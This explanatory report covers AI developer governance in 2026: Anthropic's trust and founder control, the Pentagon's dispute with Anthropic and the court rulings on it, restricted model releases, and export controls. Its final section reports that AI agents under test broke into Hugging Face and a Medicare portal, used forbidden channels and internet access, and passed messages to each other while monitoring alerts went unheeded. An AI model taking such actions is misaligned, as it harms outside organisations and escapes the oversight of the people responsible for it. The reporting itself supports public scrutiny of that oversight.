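The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them has a financial stake in Anthropic.

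Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves, according to Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog whose account matches the company's original plan. Voters and public officials have no part in the choice. OpenAI's nonprofit directors picked their successors in the same way.

The outside lawyers who designed the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, later two, and then three. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

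The trustees' main power is choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but they do not approve the training or release of a model. In 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes the same from the 2026 prospectus.

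The trust could still cause a dismissal indirectly. Its four directors could outvote the other three, and if they refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would. That would take longer than the OpenAI board's vote did in 2023 and give management more warning. The majority may also be less secure than it looks, because thezvi describes the rules for one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the rest.

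Several groups might be able to overrule the trustees, and these groups' powers seem to have changed when Anthropic prepared to go public. Before that, a large enough majority of investors could dismiss the trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), a legal paper, calls this provision a "kill switch". *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

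The charter also protected the trust in some ways. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one reader's analysis of the version in force before the listing, the Class T share lasted until the trust decided to convert it, and the company could not take away the trust's powers while the share existed. Anthropic also had to give the trustees five days to intervene before a sale of shares carrying half or more of the votes. The analysis covers only the charter, so the trust's own rules might still allow an override.

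After reading the new prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, which implies that the founders cannot do it alone. Outside investors could not do it through the general vote without the founders, who hold most of that vote. The employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, and those votes disappear when the founders' share does.

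Something like an alliance of founders and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote and had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a lawful way to side with the founders. After Altman's return, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could.

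An override makes sense because trustees who choose one another could become incompetent, or come under the influence of a government or a rival, and somebody has to be able to correct that. But the people best placed to correct these trustees are those whose decisions the trustees are supposed to watch. The trust is probably a strong check on investors who want faster profits, but a weak one on founders whose staff support them.

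### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have no equivalent of the trust. Their founders keep control mostly through shares that carry extra votes, a common arrangement at American technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | What could loosen that control |
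|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with most of the votes | Musk's own choice to give up votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% in 2025 | Zuckerberg's own choice to give up votes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half between them in 2025 | A disagreement between the two |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% through Class F, though the trust elects most directors | A deadlock, or the departure of five founders |

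Musk controls both Starlink and xAI through his votes at SpaceX. Reuters wrote that SpaceX's listing had concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's would spread it among a close group of executives.

At Meta, each Class A share carries one vote and each of Zuckerberg's Class B shares carries ten, so the directors who supervise him as chief executive depend on his votes for their seats. He also chairs the board. The board can still dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors.

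Page and Brin also hold shares that carry ten votes each. They founded Google and sit on Alphabet's board, but neither runs the company day to day. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, controls no comparable block of votes. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a safety proposal, Alphabet's other shareholders would decide it, which could not happen at Meta.

Only one person at SpaceX, one at Meta, and two acting together at Alphabet could therefore use a shareholder vote to stop a decision. At SpaceX and Meta, that person is also the chief executive, so the vote is no check on him.

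### Taking a controlling founder to court

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue. They usually bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors or a controlling shareholder on the company's behalf.

Such a suit has worked at Meta. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could sell stock for his philanthropy without losing control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a similar plan, a two-for-one stock split in which it will issue non-voting Class C shares on 19 January 2027. Within a week, a shareholder challenged it in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, also faced a suit over a similar plan. The lawyer writing in Legal 500 expects Meta to do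 better than Cloudflare because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg his votes.

The first lawsuit had an effect for nine years, but it concerned the value of shareholders' votes. A shareholder who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model would find it much harder to sue, because courts leave business decisions to directors unless the directors acted disloyally, in bad faith or with gross carelessness.

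Companies can also move to a state whose courts or laws suit them better, as Standard Oil did when it moved to New Jersey. SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay award at Tesla. A higher court later restored the award. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, which would be $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion. To avoid losing business, Delaware also limited suits against controlling shareholders that year.

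Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires its directors to consider the people the company affects, but those people have no right to sue. Shareholders can sue to enforce the duty if they own at least 2% of the company or, because it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Many investment funds could meet that test, but they would be suing as investors, whose most likely complaint is that the directors gave safety too much weight.

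### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Meta and Alphabet report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. The proposal won about 17% of the votes at Meta and slightly more at Alphabet.

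Those results understate outside shareholders' support. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes, and management opposed the proposal. If he voted against it, the other shareholders could have cast at most 39% of the total, so the 17% in favor was more than two-fifths of their votes. Apple has no controlling shareholder, and a February 2024 proposal there for a report on its use of AI won 37.5%. That was a strong result for such a proposal, but it failed.

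Even if these proposals had passed, each would have produced only a report. None asked a company to delay a model or let outsiders examine its internal deployment. A report could help a regulator that had the power to act, and shareholders sometimes notice a problem early. For years, shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted and they didn't have the votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times.

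The largest investors rarely support such proposals. BlackRock, the world's biggest asset manager, supported about 4% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. Vanguard, the second biggest, supported none at American companies that season. Both said that many proposals were badly drafted or too prescriptive, which is true of some. A founder's majority is only one reason that proposals on AI fail, because at companies without a controlling founder, most of the votes belong to institutions that usually support management.

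### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia gives each share one vote, and no founder has a majority. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company in 1993 and has led it since, owned less than 4% of it in 2025. Unlike Zuckerberg, he does not have enough votes to replace directors who turn against him.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The directors reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump pressed them to. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive throughout, and it seems to have used that power, or at least threatened to, when Huang resigned.

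Nvidia's shareholders elect its directors, but they could not hold an ordinary vote on the matter in 11 days. They could replace directors at a later annual meeting. The president had no vote and no legal authority over the appointment, but he led the government that decides which advanced chips Nvidia may export. The directors therefore had reason to listen to him whether or not he mentioned exports.

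The president's intervention shows a weakness in the idea that widely spread ownership makes a company easier to control. Spread-out ownership made it easier for the board to remove Huang, but it also left the board without a powerful owner to support it when the president objected. This is true even if Huang deserved to stay. The president may have been right, and the directors may have concluded that they had made a mistake or that the company would suffer without him.

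OpenAI's directors gave way to employees and investors in 2023, while Nvidia's reversed course after pressure from an elected head of government. The Nvidia case is a poor example of democracy directing a company, though some people may regard it as one. No statute gave the president this role, and no court or legislature reviewed what he did. He also used his influence to restore an executive whom the board was trying to check.

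### Whether investors would restrain a company

Anthropic's founders argue that investors would push the company toward profits at the expense of safety. They point to two decisions that cost money. They say in the prospectus that Anthropic chose not to develop image and video generators, to keep its computing capacity for research and safety, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. An investor seeking quick returns might have objected to both. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the voting structure would also make a hostile takeover harder. A buyer with worse intentions is a real danger when the product might be transformative AI.

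History gives this argument some support. The East India Company's shareholders raised their own dividend during the Bengal famine. OpenAI's investors began working to reinstate Altman within a day of his dismissal, before they could have learned much about the board's reasons. Shareholders mostly want their shares to rise, and a pause that protects the public usually costs the company money.

The founders have the same financial interest, though. Each holds about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, worth about $21 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A founder who gives away 80% of that, as pledged, still has more than $4 billion. The pledge is generous and may make them less sensitive to the share price. But insulating the founders from investors leaves them with an incentive to earn money and takes away other people's power to object to how they weigh it.

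Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would sacrifice much. In his reading, the company plays down both the danger of its work and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and it will not slow down alone. A prospectus is a poor place to look for such promises, since lawyers write it to protect the company from disappointed investors. Even so, the share structure would let the founders keep racing as easily as stop.

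*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* argues against guardians who can override investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the company's social mission. The paper argues that this board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it intended. On this view, a kill switch is a sensible precaution. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but does not think either company has solved the underlying conflict. The comparison with an ice-cream company is limited, because a failed guardian there could at worst lose Unilever money and goodwill, while one at a frontier developer could also harm people who own no shares.

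Investors with broad holdings have a reason to want AI developers to be careful. A pension fund or index fund owns a slice of nearly every large company, so a disaster caused by one AI developer would hurt the rest of its portfolio. Such a fund might rationally want all the developers to slow down together, even if each became less profitable. But the voting records of BlackRock and Vanguard give little sign that large funds act on this reasoning. These funds also compete on low fees, which leaves little money for studying the safety of a model. And a fund that tried to coordinate a slowdown among rivals could face an antitrust suit.

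Returns give investors another reason to accept weak voting rights. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control. But an investor who expects to do well has little reason to insist on a check on the people in control, and the investors who bought Anthropic's shares knew from the prospectus that they would not have one.

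The public loses only a modest protection when shareholders cannot outvote a founder. Investors would sometimes use their votes to stop fraud, self-dealing or a plainly reckless project, because those threaten their money, but at SpaceX and Meta they cannot do so against the founder's wishes. They would rarely stop a profitable model because it endangered other people. Keeping investors out of safety decisions is defensible if another outside body can step in, and of these four companies only Anthropic has tried to create such a body by giving trustees a majority of board seats. The trust would be a stronger check if the founders and employees had to notify a public official before overruling it, as OpenAI must do before its foundation gives up its power over directors.

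## Who may use the most capable models

For most of 2026 the Trump administration and Anthropic fought over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic ruled out two uses, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal business and from every firm that supplied the armed forces. One court found those measures unlawful, but another upheld an order that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. That year Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the full abilities of some models from the public and chose who could use them.

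### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms of use, which neither side disputes. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, had looser rules than the commercial product, and officials could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these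 limits as a danger at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing wider use of Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

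Dario Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers had never considered, and that Claude might collect more about them than its users intended.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If it learned of a breach of contract, it could only object afterwards. Elon Musk, by contrast, could switch off Starlink terminals during a battle.

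### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other suppliers and would let none of them hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

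Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

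Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, under two different laws. Days later his department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had already begun cutting off access. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

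Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, wrote to Amodei about a new draft, "I think we are very close here." The two sides never reached an agreement. The military also kept using the model for a time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

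### How rival companies responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI said it had obtained as "safety theater". He was not neutral, and OpenAI may have won limits that mattered. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

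Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs on its side. In the California case, associations of government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. A company could therefore do business with the Pentagon and still want the courts to stop the Pentagon from punishing a supplier that refused it.

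Anthropic's refusal denied the government one product but did not stop it from seeking the same capabilities elsewhere. A company that rejects a use on principle loses the contract, and the use may go ahead with a competitor's model. The same collective-action problem discourages a developer from slowing down on its own.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the laws. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

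| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding functions to it or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, extracting data from it or otherwise manipulating it |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
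| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. Her final ruling in August held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with the company. The government first claimed that Anthropic might have a hidden way into its deployed models, but later dropped the claim. According to Lin's order, its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that had attacked them in the press.

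The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also noted that the government had obeyed her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm from it.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war. Its September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that because Anthropic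 shapes each new version of Claude in training, it could build in refusals that denied the military a function it needed, even though it could not alter a model already in use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and hostile, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". A supplier that openly enforces its contract does not fit that description. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat itself.

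The courts disagreed about motive as well. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. That is plausible for an order covering only the Pentagon's own purchases. It is less plausible for the posts in which the president and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and tried to cut it off from customers outside the dispute. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason, so the contract dispute is hard to separate from the company's public criticism.

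On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence, however, and full appeals courts rehear very few decisions.

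At the start of December 2026, one designation against Anthropic was therefore blocked and the other was in force. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only once to create risks for businesses that use Claude in federal work. The surviving order is narrower in practice than Hegseth's original ban. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products or certify that they do not use them, but only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

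### The case for the government

Hegseth appealed to democracy, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president whose wars they dislike and Congress can cut off funding, but neither has such power over Anthropic's founders. Laws already govern surveillance and the use of force, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions substitutes its judgment for that of lawmakers. If each supplier did this, officers would have to follow a different set of company rules for every tool they used.

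Anyone who supports racing to build AI so that democracies control it should be uncomfortable dismissing this argument, because it is an argument for that same control.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an attack could hardly wait for a supplier's permission. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January. Michael said the conversation made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

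The evidence for these worries was mixed. Before the Pentagon imposed the penalties, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in that operation, and the company suggested that the executive's question had been misunderstood. The government also relied on Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the D.C. Circuit did not require proof of bad faith. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the secretary's concern was reasonable. They thought it was, because lives could depend on whether a model carried out a request.

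### The case for the company

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted different terms. On this view, Anthropic decided only what its own product could be used for, and the government could still pursue any policy with another company's product. A private firm may ordinarily refuse work it thinks is wrong, just as a printer may refuse to publish a pamphlet.

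A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. It can state those limits without setting military policy, just as an aircraft manufacturer can publish a maximum speed. This reasoning fits Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons fairly well, since Amodei described that objection as a judgment about what Claude could do safely at present. It only partly fits the objection to surveillance, because Anthropic considered mass surveillance of Americans a violation of their rights and would presumably have objected more strongly to a model that did it well.

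The right to refuse is easiest to defend when the customer has alternatives. Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink, but the Pentagon had at least eight other companies to turn to within about two months. If one developer pulled far ahead, its terms of service would come much closer to setting national policy, and the government's argument would be stronger.

Michael still describes the restrictions as broader than those in the court record. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic would not let the military use its software for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. The record shows only two limits by the end of the negotiations, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. He may have been describing earlier terms, or interpreting the limit on autonomous warfare broadly. The difference matters because a supplier that rejected all weapons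 work would be far less useful to a defence department than one that rejected only those two uses.

The government's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not justify trying to stop unrelated companies from trading with Anthropic or threatening Anthropic's staff with criminal consequences. Democracy also requires limits on what an elected executive can do to its critics, and in this case a court enforced some of those limits.

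### Limits that Congress could set

Both sides were asking for an arrangement that no legislature had approved. A clause allowing all lawful uses protects the public only as well as existing law does, so if Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, the clause leaves a gap. A contractual ban fills that gap badly because it covers only one company's product, the public usually cannot read it, and the company can bargain it away, as Anthropic did with most of its earlier restrictions.

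A statute would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon, and legislators would have to defend it in public. Congress has started work on one. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the autumn, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to write such limits into the bill for the 2027 fiscal year in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The bill was still moving through Congress in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

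The strongest objection to waiting for Congress is delay. The Pentagon took about nine weeks to go from Hegseth's ultimatum to eight replacement suppliers. A defence bill takes most of a year, and members can drop a provision from the final text at any point. Someone has to decide what the models may do in the meantime, and in 2026 the executive branch and the companies that accepted its terms did so.

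### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The Pentagon dispute concerned what an approved customer could do with a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted who could have one at all, by keeping Claude Mythos Preview, its model skilled at finding security flaws, off general sale. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, through which it would supply the model for defensive cybersecurity work, such as securing critical software.

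Only organisations that wanted Mythos for defence could use it, and Anthropic decided which of them qualified. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several federal agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave some government bodies access. In mid-April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model around that time.

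The government's role was thus to receive information and, later, to use the model. Anthropic chose to tell officials about Mythos before its outside release, which gave them a chance to object, but the company may already have deployed the model internally by then.

These talks took place within weeks of the president's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, an order Lin had by then blocked. To reconcile the two positions, Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing flaws. But Lin wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One explanation is that officials needed the model more than they feared its maker, much as they kept relying on SpaceX while quarrelling with Musk.

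### The 18 days of Fable 5

Anthropic published its safety report on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Harris and Cho, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The suspension of Fable 5 therefore lasted about 18 days and began with a decision by the government, not Anthropic.

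The most likely reason, judging by the type of control and its timing, is that officials feared what users abroad could do with the models. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and Anthropic's *System Card* for the models had said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though not enough to cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The administration was also in court against Anthropic that month, and a reader of Lin's August ruling might suspect that the dispute played some part. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

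An export control can disrupt a product at home as well as abroad. A company that serves a model over the internet may not know where its users are or which of them are foreign nationals. Until it can tell, withdrawing the model from everyone may be the only safe way to comply.

The episode shows that the executive branch can interrupt the release of a frontier model within days. It had legal authority and knew of the release almost at once. No board or shareholder has done anything comparable at Anthropic. But the department used a power Congress had designed for trade on a matter Congress had never debated, and it removed the controls on its own authority less than three weeks later. Companies and members of the public who thought it had acted too harshly, or removed the controls too soon, had little time to challenge it.

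### GPT-6 Astra and its testers

OpenAI sold the public a restricted version of its most capable model and reserved the full version for a few users. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began the general release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

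| Model | Who imposed the restriction | Who could use it | Part the government played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Organisations doing defensive security work, and later some public agencies | Officials received a briefing before outside release |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, reportedly | Access suspended from 12 to 30 June | It imposed the export controls and lifted them |
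| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber capabilities | OpenAI | A small group of testers | Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version before release |

OpenAI defined the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and chose the restriction. It also decides when to relax the restriction, and has said it plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The British institute published its results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). It may have shared them with OpenAI earlier, but a testing body's warning does not stop a release.

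### Should companies decide who gets access?

The safety argument for restricted release is that defenders who get a model first can fix some software flaws before attackers learn to find them. A model that finds flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Repairs are slow, because someone has to write a fix and then every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. A company can also easily lift a restriction that proves too cautious, but it can't undo a break-in that an unrestricted model made possible.

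Defenders may keep this advantage for only a few months, since Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four. It could end sooner if a competitor released a similar model. Even so, four months is enough time to repair a lot of important software, and it would be strange to ask a company to give up that benefit because no public body had organised something better.

The objection is that a company which rations such a model decides whom to protect first. Its choice between a large bank and a small hospital, or between an American agency and an allied government, affects people who never bought its product. Governments make similar choices about vaccines and radio frequencies, but usually under published rules, and an applicant who loses can often appeal. A hospital that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away has no comparable right. A developer also has commercial reasons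 to favour its best customers and investors. Google and Amazon, which have invested in Anthropic, would each gain from seeing flaws in their own software before others did. These incentives are a reason to want outside scrutiny of the selection, though they do not show that Anthropic chose unfairly.

Public agencies are among those applying for access. When the National Security Agency needs a company's permission to use the best available tool for finding weaknesses in American networks, how well it can do its job depends partly on that company's decision. The agency can buy other models or build its own, but even a few months' delay could matter in its work.

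Letting the executive branch decide would also be dangerous in 2026. A federal judge had just found that the administration punished a developer for criticising it. Officials with unchecked power to decide who may use the most capable models could reward friendly companies, deny access to unfriendly ones, and cite national security to conceal their reasons. People who distrust Amodei or Altman with this power have good grounds to distrust an unconstrained president with it too.

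A law could leave technical judgments to developers and testers and set public rules for the other decisions. It could set the criteria for early access and require a company to notify an agency before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. It could also let rejected applicants appeal to someone other than the company, and require officials who block a release to give reasons that a judge could review. Anthropic's briefings and the June export controls show that parts of this are already practical, but the company and the department each chose when to act, and either could handle the next model differently.

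## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had breached three organisations. No employee told the agents to do any of this.

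All of these break-ins happened while companies were training or testing models internally. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June after Anthropic announced it, but officials get no such notice of an internal test. What outsiders knew about the break-ins depended on what the companies noticed and when they chose to tell anyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June alert appears in the company's technical report, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

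| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a forbidden message board, and agents using the internet without permission | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an outage, makes repairs and later lets testing resume | 6 days before |
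| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 days after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | 46 days after |

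OpenAI took between seven and eight weeks from the first observation to understand what its agents had done. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that agents had found a way to exchange messages, although another team had seen an agent doing so in May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Only OpenAI could stop the tests. Its on-call staff considered doing so on 27 June and decided against it. If they had stopped testing then until somebody understood the alert, they might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. Staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face could defend only its own systems, which it did. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and ending the activity there.

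The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may also have had the power to halt the tests. In July, after the attack was over, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings.

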